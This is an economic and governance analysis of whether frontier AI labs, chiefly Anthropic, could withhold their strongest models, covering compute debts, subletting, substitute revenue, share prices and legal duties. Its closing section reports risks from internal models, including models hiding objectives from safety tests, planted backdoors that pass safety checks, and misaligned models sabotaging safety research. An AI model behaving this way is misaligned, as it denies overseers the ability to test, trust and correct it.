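If Anthropic ran short of money, part of the loss would fall on its suppliers. The cloud companies are the safest of these because they own the machines. Anthropic pays as they deliver capacity, so if it stopped paying, they could stop building for it and rent the existing machines to someone else, though they would lose future sales. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of orders still to fulfil at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equalled about 19 percent of that.

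Amazon and Google would also lose as shareholders, since together they own about 28 percent of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values their holdings at more than $300 billion at the IPO price. A 10 percent fall in the shares would cost the two companies about $30 billion on paper, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum payments to them, which average $27.5 billion a year.

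A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent is supposed to repay the lenders. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so it could have to pay most of what the lenders were owed if the rent stopped. Under the $42 billion agreement, it might also be holding notes that Anthropic had issued instead of paying rent. The two sums may overlap because both concern leased chips, but either would be a large loss from one customer. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

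The lenders bear the risk on the $6 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, and on the guaranteed portion if Broadcom fails to pay. Epoch AI counts nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including loans for five data centres run by the cloud company Fluidstack. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Epoch AI therefore treats it as a good test of whether investors will lend against an AI company's future growth. Broadcom's guarantee makes it a weaker test, because many of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's ability to pay as well as Anthropic's.

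Smaller suppliers have fewer other businesses to absorb a loss. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a site in Kentucky with about 401 megawatts of capacity. It is due to deliver that capacity between late 2027 and early 2028. If Anthropic failed after that, TeraWulf would have to find another tenant for a very large, specialised building.

These companies have good reason to help a lab through a temporary cash shortage, since its bankruptcy would cost them more than late payments. They also have good reason to want the lab to sell its best model. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

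### Can a lab resell the capacity it does not need?

A lab with spare computing capacity can evidently rent it out when computing is scarce. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents capacity in its two Colossus data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

A lab with long contracts might even profit from subletting its computing capacity. At the prices Anthropic was paying for short-term computing, such a lab could charge more than it pays, at least while the shortage lasts. But unlike SpaceX, which controls its data centres, Anthropic rents most of its capacity and would probably need its suppliers' permission to sublet. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published, including many of the prices. Some of its capacity also uses chips designed by Google or Amazon, so a buyer accustomed to Nvidia's chips would have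 to adapt its software.

Reselling capacity could still help considerably. If Anthropic sublet half of its contracted capacity from October 2027 at 70 percent of what it paid, it would recover about $41 billion a year. If its revenue halved, its cash would then last until October 2030, more than a year longer than in the table.

The price Anthropic could get for subletting computing capacity would depend on why it had capacity to spare. If it had withheld its best model and lost customers to OpenAI and Google, those companies would need more machines, and Anthropic could probably sublet its own on good terms. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, other labs would be trying to get rid of capacity too, and Anthropic might recover very little.

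## Can a lab earn enough from a model it does not sell?

The income from subletting machines does not depend on how good the lab's models are. A withheld model could also earn money if the lab used it to speed up research on the next model, build products, or start its own ventures in fields such as drug discovery. The lab could also sell access to a few governments or companies at a high price.

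The amount these substitutes must bring in depends on how long the lab withholds the model. In July and August, Fable accounted for 8 to 11 percent of business spending on Anthropic's models. At the third quarter's annual revenue pace of $67.8 billion, that share is worth between $5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Anthropic would need to replace roughly that much at first, since customers could still buy its other models. If it later fell so far behind its competitors that its revenue halved, it would need to replace about $34 billion a year. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each substitute could bring in either amount.

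| Substitute | When cash arrives | Possible size | Outside customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research | When a later model goes on sale | Perhaps very large, but nobody has measured it | Yes |
| Products | Within months to a year | Could cover the smaller sum | Yes |
| Drug discovery | 2033 or later | Small at first | Buyers of medicines |
| Financial trading | Within days or weeks | Unknown, and shrinks as rivals catch up | No |
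| Gated access at a high price | Almost at once | Could cover the smaller sum | Yes, but only a few hundred |

### Faster research on the next model

The most detailed figures on internal use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. In October, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, completed without human help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so the increase may partly reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

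The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, valued at the prices that API customers pay. Suppose a lab has 3,000 researchers who each use that much on 250 working days:

**3,000 researchers × 250 days × $2,400 = $1.8 billion a year**

The true total for a lab of that size would probably be higher, because a few very heavy users pull the average above the median. According to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September, the median in August was just over $600 a day, while the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. The average must therefore have been at least $940 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

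The lab earns none of the $1.8 billion, because nobody pays it. Running the agents would cost the lab between $270 million and $720 million a year if serving the model costs 15 to 40 cents per dollar of list price, the range implied by the margins used earlier. For a lab short of chips, the opportunity cost could be as much as $1.8 billion, but only if customers would have paid full price for all the capacity the agents use.

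The sum does not measure the value of the research either. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment can use as many tokens as one that finds a better way to train models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". In the sample of ideas that OpenAI examined, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One such insight could be worth far more than the tokens used to produce it.

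List prices will become an even worse guide if use keeps growing. Emberson tracked the same measure of spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. After five more doublings, the 3,000 researchers' spending on this measure would reach about $58 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire annualised revenue. That would not mean the company's research had become more valuable than its whole business by spring, because the company would have run out of machines.

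A survey of 101 people at OpenAI comes closer to measuring value. The median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests researchers find the agents very useful, though the trade was hypothetical.

The pace of progress is an even better measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR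 guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Together, the 1.9 and 80 percent figures imply that AI gave Anthropic nearly nine extra months of progress in a year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers its research methods valuable.

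Nine months of extra progress could greatly increase a lab's sales. Zhang and colleagues estimate that on OpenRouter, a lead equal to about a year of the market's progress multiplies a small model's share by roughly 15. But the lab earns this money only if it sells the improved model, so a lab that withheld every new model would get faster research but no sales from it. Its rivals also use AI in their research, so some of the extra progress only keeps the lab level with them.

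A lab can also use a model for research while selling it. Anthropic and OpenAI staff were using agents heavily while both companies were selling flagship models. Withholding the model adds only the benefits of denying rivals the same help and freeing the chips that would have served customers.

The value of the freed chips depends on how much computing limits research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

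**Speed of discovery is proportional to √(research labour × computing for experiments)**

A lab would need four to nine times as much effective labour to make discovery two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models.

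In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, including about $2.4 billion to serve customers. If it had served nobody and used all those machines for research, its researchers would have had about 37 percent more computing. By the same formula, they would have made discoveries roughly 17 percent faster. The company would have given up $16.3 billion in revenue. Withholding only Fable would have freed a small fraction of those machines.

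A lab that withheld a model would at least put the freed machines to use quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers used 59 percent less computing for reinforcement learning on models of that class, but about 85 percent of the freed computing went to other models.

Denying rivals the model could matter more than the chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. If progress keeps speeding up, a lab with a small head start in automated research could steadily widen its lead. Leaving aside the dangers of automated research, this is the best commercial reason for withholding a model. The lab would still need other income until it had something to sell.

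### Selling products instead of the model

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (Big Technology, July 2026), the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues that labs might do better to sell what they build with their best models than to sell the models themselves. He treats the size of a lab's lead as the deciding factor. A lab far ahead of almost everyone should sell its model at a high markup, because customers have no comparable alternative. If several labs have similarly capable models, competition drives down the price of access, and the profits go to whoever makes the best products or owns the computing power.

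Kantrowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are between these positions, with a narrow lead over Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese open-weight developers. The two labs will probably have to compete on products eventually. Selling their best models now helps other software companies build rival products, so the labs might gain by keeping those models to themselves while they are still ahead. They could then build applications that nobody with an older model could match. He thinks established software companies are vulnerable because their products are old and their organisations rigid. The labs are already moving in this direction with Claude Code, Claude Design and OpenAI's ChatGPT "superapp".

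Kantrowitz concedes that keeping the latest models off the market would "likely demolish" the labs' API revenue, which would be a serious problem for companies preparing to sell shares. He also quotes Altman, who rejected the idea that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing".

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that Altman raised this concern again in August, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and the gains. But OpenAI earns a lot by selling access, so it currently gives up little by following this principle. These statements are therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if withholding models became more profitable.

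Withholding its most capable model probably would not demolish a lab's revenue in the first few months. Customers spend most of their money on cheaper models, which the lab could keep selling. A collapse in revenue becomes more plausible after rivals release something better than those models, because many API customers can leave at short notice.

The narrow lead, typically about six weeks, is also a weakness in the plan because it gives a lab little time to build a product that others cannot copy. But the product may keep its customers after the lead ends, because a company that has trained its staff on an application and connected it to its own records will not switch as soon as a rival could build something similar.

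Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025, and its run-rate revenue passed $2.5 billion the following February. Two or three more products like it would cover the $5 billion to $7.5 billion that Anthropic would lose at first by withholding its top model. But Claude Code ran on models that anyone could also buy through the API, so Anthropic did not need to withhold them for the product to grow. It also grew during a boom in AI coding, and other kinds of software may not grow as fast.

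If a lab's product runs on the withheld model, the lab must serve the model to every user, and people may misuse it or copy its abilities through the product. If the lab only uses the model to write ordinary software, it can sell that software without exposing the model or paying to run it for customers. But the software would lack the general intelligence that customers buy from an AI company, and a rival could copy its features.

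Anthropic's Claude Science resembles the products that some of the employees who spoke to Mills have in mind. It combines databases, laboratory tools and computing power that scientists would otherwise need dozens of programs to use, according to MedCity News (2026). A researcher can ask it to screen for a promising drug compound, and it runs the analysis and returns the results. Because users can give it such broad instructions, a withheld model used in it would still be exposed to a wide range of requests unless Anthropic limited what they could ask.

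The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk plans to use Claude Science, according to Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*. Large customers like Novo can pay well, but they can also choose other suppliers. A lab that sells products instead of model access still needs its customers to keep buying.

### The lab's own businesses

A lab could use the model to run its own business instead of selling access to it. Some industry observers expect labs to eventually make most of their profit this way, because competition will keep the price of access low while training costs keep rising. They usually cite financial trading, since some strategies already depend on software that reads company reports and news quickly.

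An advantage in trading loses value when others have it too. Suppose a firm notices a price difference that lets it earn 1 percent on $100 million of trades, or $1 million. If a competitor notices it too, the two may bid against each other until the margin falls to 0.5 percent. They then split $500,000, so the original firm earns a quarter of what it did. A lab that sells its best model to trading firms weakens this kind of advantage and collects only a fee for the tokens.

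Supporters of using a withheld model for trading put the trading industry's revenue at about $200 billion a year. Anthropic would need about 3 percent of that to replace Fable's sales, and about 17 percent to replace half of its total revenue. A lab with a much better model than anyone else could conceivably win the smaller share. The larger share would make it one of the biggest traders in the world, and it would need a lot of capital, market data and experienced staff. Trading can also lose money, and a lab with fixed computing bills can hardly afford losses.

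The usual reply is that rivals soon catch up, within weeks for closed models and within months for open-weight ones. Once other traders have an equally good model, the lab loses its advantage. It would have to keep producing better models just to preserve its trading income, so it could not save much on research.

Critics also doubt that a lab would be good at running other businesses. Labs are good at training models, but their customers know banking, law or medicine. Similarly, the owner of a shopping centre usually leases space to people who know how to run clothes shops and cafés instead of opening its own. Supporters answer that a few fields are so profitable, and exclusive use of a model so valuable there, that a lab would gain by entering them anyway. It could still sell its second-best model to everyone else.

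The objection that rivals will catch up is weaker for drug discovery than for trading, because a company that finds a useful molecule can patent it and keep the rights after rivals have equally good models. Anthropic has begun to invest in this field. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and some research programmes of its own, a few of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed in September that the company had a laboratory for physical experiments. The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026) notes that it also bought a biotech AI start-up for $400 million in stock.

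After Anthropic's share sale, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presented its drug discovery work as part of its plan to show investors continued growth. The money would arrive very slowly. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* quotes Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan's estimate that AI could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight. Even at that speed, a programme that started in 2026 would not have a drug to sell until 2033 or 2034. If Anthropic's revenue stayed level, its cash would run out before that, by the end of 2030.

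Narasimhan also thinks better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8 to 16 percent. At the higher rate, a lab would have to start about six programmes for each drug that reached the market. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year is a major success, and Anthropic would need at least five such drugs to replace Fable's sales. It would therefore have to start more than 30 programmes and pay for all of them for years.

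Anthropic plans to concentrate on early research into diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly to learn how to build better tools for the industry, so it does not seem to be choosing diseases for profit. It could earn money sooner by licensing a promising molecule to a drug company before clinical trials, but would give up much of the later income. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that Anthropic could become a competitor to drugmakers. If Anthropic worked on profitable diseases, it might lose some of the companies that now pay for Claude.

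### A few customers at a high price

Selling access to selected customers brings in money fastest, because the lab already has the model and a way to charge for it. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview this way, charging two and a half times the price of the models that replaced it.

How much each customer uses matters more than the number of customers. If 200 organisations had access, about as many as in the expanded Glasswing programme, each would have to spend between $25 million and $37.5 million a year to match Fable's sales. That looks less extreme beside OpenAI's figures, in which one researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 a year. Each organisation would need only about 40 to 60 employees who used that much. To replace half of Anthropic's revenue, each would need to spend $170 million a year, or as much as more than 280 such employees would use.

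Large banks and technology companies could afford the smaller bill. But most customers would probably use the model less than OpenAI's researchers do, because the researchers don't pay for their tokens and people use far more of something when it is free. The researchers also work on AI, where agents are unusually useful, while a hospital or power company might need the model only to look for security flaws. Some customers would pay for the withheld model by spending less on the lab's other models, so the lab's total revenue would rise by less than the withheld model's sales.

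Governments may be able to pay more, especially for exclusive access, but they have other ways to get a model, such as the early access Anthropic promised the US government after the June shutdown. A lab that needs officials' permission to sell its products is in a poor position to demand a high price from them.

A lab can also keep its price high only while customers have no similar alternative. Anthropic's premium for Mythos lasted nine weeks, until the company put an equally capable model on general sale.

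## Would investors and owners accept it?

Income from faster research and new drugs could take years to replace the lost sales of a withheld model. By the estimates above, Anthropic has enough cash to wait, but its owners would also have to be willing to wait. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so many owners can sell if they lose patience.

### Why a company with cash still needs a good share price

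Anthropic would keep the $91.6 billion from its public offering even if its share price later collapsed, because trades between investors don't change how much money the company has. But a low price would make it harder to raise money again. To raise another $100 billion for its computing contracts, for example, Anthropic would have to give new investors about 6 percent of the company if its existing shares were worth $1.5 trillion, but about 17 percent if they were worth $500 billion.

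Staff pay also depends on the share price. Rolfes estimated in June that Anthropic, with about 5,000 employees, might be awarding them $500 million to $1.5 billion in shares every quarter, or $100,000 to $300,000 each. If the share price halved, the company would have to award twice as many shares, or pay the difference in cash, to match offers from OpenAI and Google. Some researchers might accept lower pay, since Mills describes some staff who want their companies to keep the best models internal.

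Lenders pay attention to the share price because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its debts. If the price fell a long way, they would probably charge Anthropic more to borrow, and might also charge more to suppliers that borrow to build data centres for it.

A falling share price also attracts lawsuits. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the company's prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out something important. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, and their damages depend largely on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion, so up to about $47 billion could be at stake if the shares fell to half the offer price. Withholding a model would not by itself be grounds for such a suit. Investors would have to show, for example,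 that Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model when it sold them the shares and did not tell them.

OpenAI has no public share price yet, but it plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). If it withheld its best model before then, it would have to explain the decision to new investors while they decided what to pay for its shares.

### How much growth do investors expect?

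In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Rolfes worked backwards from that price to the sales that would justify it. A simple version of the calculation is:

**Value today = (free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03)) ÷ 1.12⁴**

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs, taxes and investment. The formula assumes that investors want a return of 12 percent a year and that free cash flow grows by 3 percent a year after 2030. The part in the outer brackets is the value of the business in 2030, and dividing it by 1.12⁴ gives the value four years earlier. On these assumptions, a $965 billion valuation requires about $133 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Rolfes gives a range of $120 billion to $135 billion. If Anthropic eventually turns 30 to 35 percent of its revenue into free cash flow, it will need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

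The listing raised these expectations. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in an $81.3 billion offering. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or roughly $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares it may have to issue later, for example to staff.

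News reports use both measures. On 3 December, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) valued the company at $1.57 trillion, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued it at nearly $2.2 trillion. The share prices they quoted differed by less than 3 percent.

The table applies Rolfes's assumptions to the fully diluted values. The growth rates apply for four years, starting from the third quarter's annualized revenue of $67.8 billion.

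| Valuation | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May funding round) | $120–135 billion | $345–450 billion | 50–61% |
| $1.5 trillion (November offer price) | $187–210 billion | $536–700 billion | 68–79% |
| $2.2 trillion (3 December) | $274–308 billion | $787 billion–$1.03 trillion | 85–97% |

The listing came about five months after Rolfes's estimate, and adjusting for that would lower the last two rows by around 5 percent. Even so, the offer price implies that Anthropic's revenue in 2030 will exceed the $403 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, took in during 2025. Anthropic appeared to grow 4 or 5 percent a month in August and September, which compounds to 60 to 80 percent a year. It would have to keep up roughly that pace for four years to justify $83 a share.

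A short delay would do limited damage to the valuation. If a delay pushed all of Anthropic's future cash flow back by three months, a $1.5 trillion valuation would fall by about 2.8 percent, or $42 billion. That is much more than the $4.9 billion of gross profit lost in the costliest three-month delay estimated earlier, because this calculation assumes that the company never makes up the lost time.

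Years of withholding could destroy most of Anthropic's value. If revenue stayed level, the company's cash would last until late 2030, but by the same method it would be worth only $145 billion to $190 billion, roughly a tenth of its value at the offer price. Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes Anthropic would turn 30 percent of revenue into free cash flow, which it could not do at that level of revenue while paying its computing bills. The company could therefore lose its investors years before it ran out of money.

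Uncertainty about future releases could cost investors more than a short delay would. After the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky predicted "re-rating pressure" in a message to Axios, meaning that investors might pay less for the same expected sales. If investors could no longer tell when a lab would be allowed to sell its next model, and so demanded an annual return of 13 percent instead of 12, the $1.5 trillion valuation would fall by about 13 percent, or nearly $200 billion.

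Mark Pincus, who has invested in both labs, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Investors might therefore accept a delay that a lab announces itself, with dates and conditions, more readily than an unexpected government order. A lab that withheld models with no stated end would create the same uncertainty for investors as the government did.

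### How Anthropic's shares moved after the listing

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price, although worries about AI had pushed the main US share indexes to seven-month lows. On 24 November, Axios published Mills's report on employees' fears about unreleased models. The shares fell as low as $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91 (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*).

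The fall had other possible causes. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) described it as part of a wider sell-off in technology shares by investors worried about high valuations, spending on computing and rising interest rates. The shares had also missed a rally the day before. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic一度暴跌14%，创始人套现逾5.6亿美元* (2026) added two explanations. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks running the offering. Nvidia had also just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promotes the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear.

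On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. They closed at $106.45, up about 16 percent, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

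This does not show that investors liked the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reports that technology shares were rebounding. At midday, Anthropic was up 9.9 percent, the memory-chip maker Micron 7.3 percent and Broadcom 4.9 percent. MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Reuters cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares in the offering by the end of the year.

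Some investors may already have known about the delay, which was probably the one Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. In it, the company said it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to guard against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

The shares kept rising and reached $123.93 during trading on 4 December, their seventh straight day of gains (第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026)). The offering covered only 8 or 9 percent of Anthropic's existing shares, which helps explain such large swings. With so few shares for sale, moderate buying or selling can move the price a long way.

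Investors evidently did not abandon Anthropic over a six-week delay, but the delay was to training, and the company kept selling Fable 5.2 throughout. Nobody yet knows how the market would value a listed lab that kept a finished model off sale for a year.

### Who can decide to withhold a model?

Anthropic's executives can decide not to release a model, and outside shareholders could do little to stop them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.

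Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and the company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. An investor who opposed withholding a model could therefore complain or sell, but could not outvote the founders by buying more shares.

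The trust may have less power than it appears to. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and he expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. He also considers it a good general governance body but not one focused on AI safety. If he is right about the voting rules, employees have some formal influence over disputes between the founders and the trust, such as one in which the trust wanted to withhold a model and the founders wanted to sell it.

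OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

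On paper, this gives OpenAI a clearer way to withhold a model than Anthropic has. But when the structure began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation's main asset was its roughly one-quarter stake in the company, so it would also lose money if withholding a model reduced OpenAI's value.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic's public benefit status as a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, and suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it. The comparison seems doubtful, because OpenAI's company is also a public benefit corporation and its foundation has an explicit power to stop releases. Anthropic's public offering was still the largest on record, whatever discount investors applied.

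Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation without a special public purpose. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own shares with ten votes each and together control slightly more than half the votes. They could support a decision to withhold a model even if every other shareholder opposed it. But Alphabet has no outside body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that could force such a decision on them.

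### What the law allows and requires

All three companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely overturn a decision if the directors were well informed and had no personal conflict of interest. Even Alphabet's directors could lawfully withhold a profitable model if they believed this would serve the company in the long run, for example by avoiding a disaster that would ruin its reputation. Shareholder law is therefore a weak justification for releasing a model the directors consider dangerous.

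Public benefit corporation status is equally weak as a way to stop a lab from releasing a model. Directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and the company's public purpose, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A wealthy employee could meet that threshold, but members of the public without enough shares could not sue on this ground.

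California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes the framework the company uses to comply with SB 53 from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers decisions about developing and releasing models and remains voluntary.

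Anthropic can change that policy at any time. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions between February and July 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* says the company weakened its safety pledge in that period. A commentary on the website LessWrong, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy ultimately depends on trust in the company. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are somewhat stronger, because state officials can try to enforce them.

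### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover risks. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives from safety tests. It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

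EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. Anthropic also warned that its directors' wider duties could conflict with financial performance and affect its share value.

Mowshowitz, writing two days after the filing, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. A month later, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". The warnings to investors and the spokesperson's statement both leave Anthropic free to release or withhold a model, and neither includes an amount of revenue it would give up or a test result that would make it withhold one.

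Anthropic warned investors that it might put safety ahead of sales, so those who bought the shares will find it hard to claim in court that they weren't told. The warnings are weak evidence of what the company intends, because lawyers guard against such claims by listing many risks in a prospectus that the company never expects to face.

Anthropic's actions since the listing provide somewhat better evidence. Besides postponing its next model, it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes Amodei as writing that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A commitment to stop goes well beyond a six-week delay,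 but Anthropic's own leaders would decide when the condition had been met.

Employees who fear that executives will choose profits may not trust them to decide whether to withhold a model. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks have become. If Anthropic's founders release a model against their researchers' advice, it is more likely to be because they need money for computing or fear falling behind OpenAI than because shareholders forced them to.

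## Does keeping a model inside the company make it safe, and what does that cost?

When executives withhold a model, their own staff usually go on using it, often for work that matters more to the company than anything a customer would ask for. When employees' fears became public in November, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The events of 2026 largely support this. A lab that doesn't sell a model still has to pay to guard against theft and against the model itself.

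### Which risks does withholding reduce?

Withholding a model protects best against misuse by people outside the company. Criminals cannot use a model to write malware if they cannot query it, and rivals cannot distil it without seeing its outputs. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing a model before release can prevent many harms of this kind, but objects to treating the model as completely safe before release.

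Withholding a model makes it more attractive to steal. In their 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign government that waits for the public release will stay months behind, so it has to steal internal models to reach the frontier. A thief who takes the parameters can then run the model without any safeguards.

Delaney and Acharya describe a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 deters hobbyists and level 5 should hold off the world's most capable attackers. Google rated the security of its Gemini 2.5 model at level 2. Access can also leak by accident. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. METR adds that training a model is much less reversible than using or releasing it. A lab can withdraw a product, but it has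 to guard the model's parameters for as long as it keeps them.

A model can also do damage inside the lab, where staff connect it to source code and the machines that train other models. Any fault it has may spread to later models, because labs use current models to write training data and software for them. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers altered a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. In 2024 other researchers built models that passed safety tests but misbehaved only under particular conditions. The researchers planted the faults on purpose in both experiments, so the results show only that a fault could spread this way.

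Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, according to Nolan. Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. The risk to safety research is the most awkward, because Anthropic relies on that research to decide whether to trust its models. Anthropic also warned that it may become worse at measuring alignment.

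The hardest danger to assess is concentrated power. Governments and the public learn most of what a model can do when people start using it. A lab with sole use of a very capable model could build up wealth and influence without outsiders noticing. It would also need fewer employees, who are the people best placed to object or warn somebody. At present, labs lead their rivals by only a few weeks, which limits how far this can go. That limit would be much weaker if automated research let one lab pull steadily ahead.

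### What did unreleased models do in 2026?

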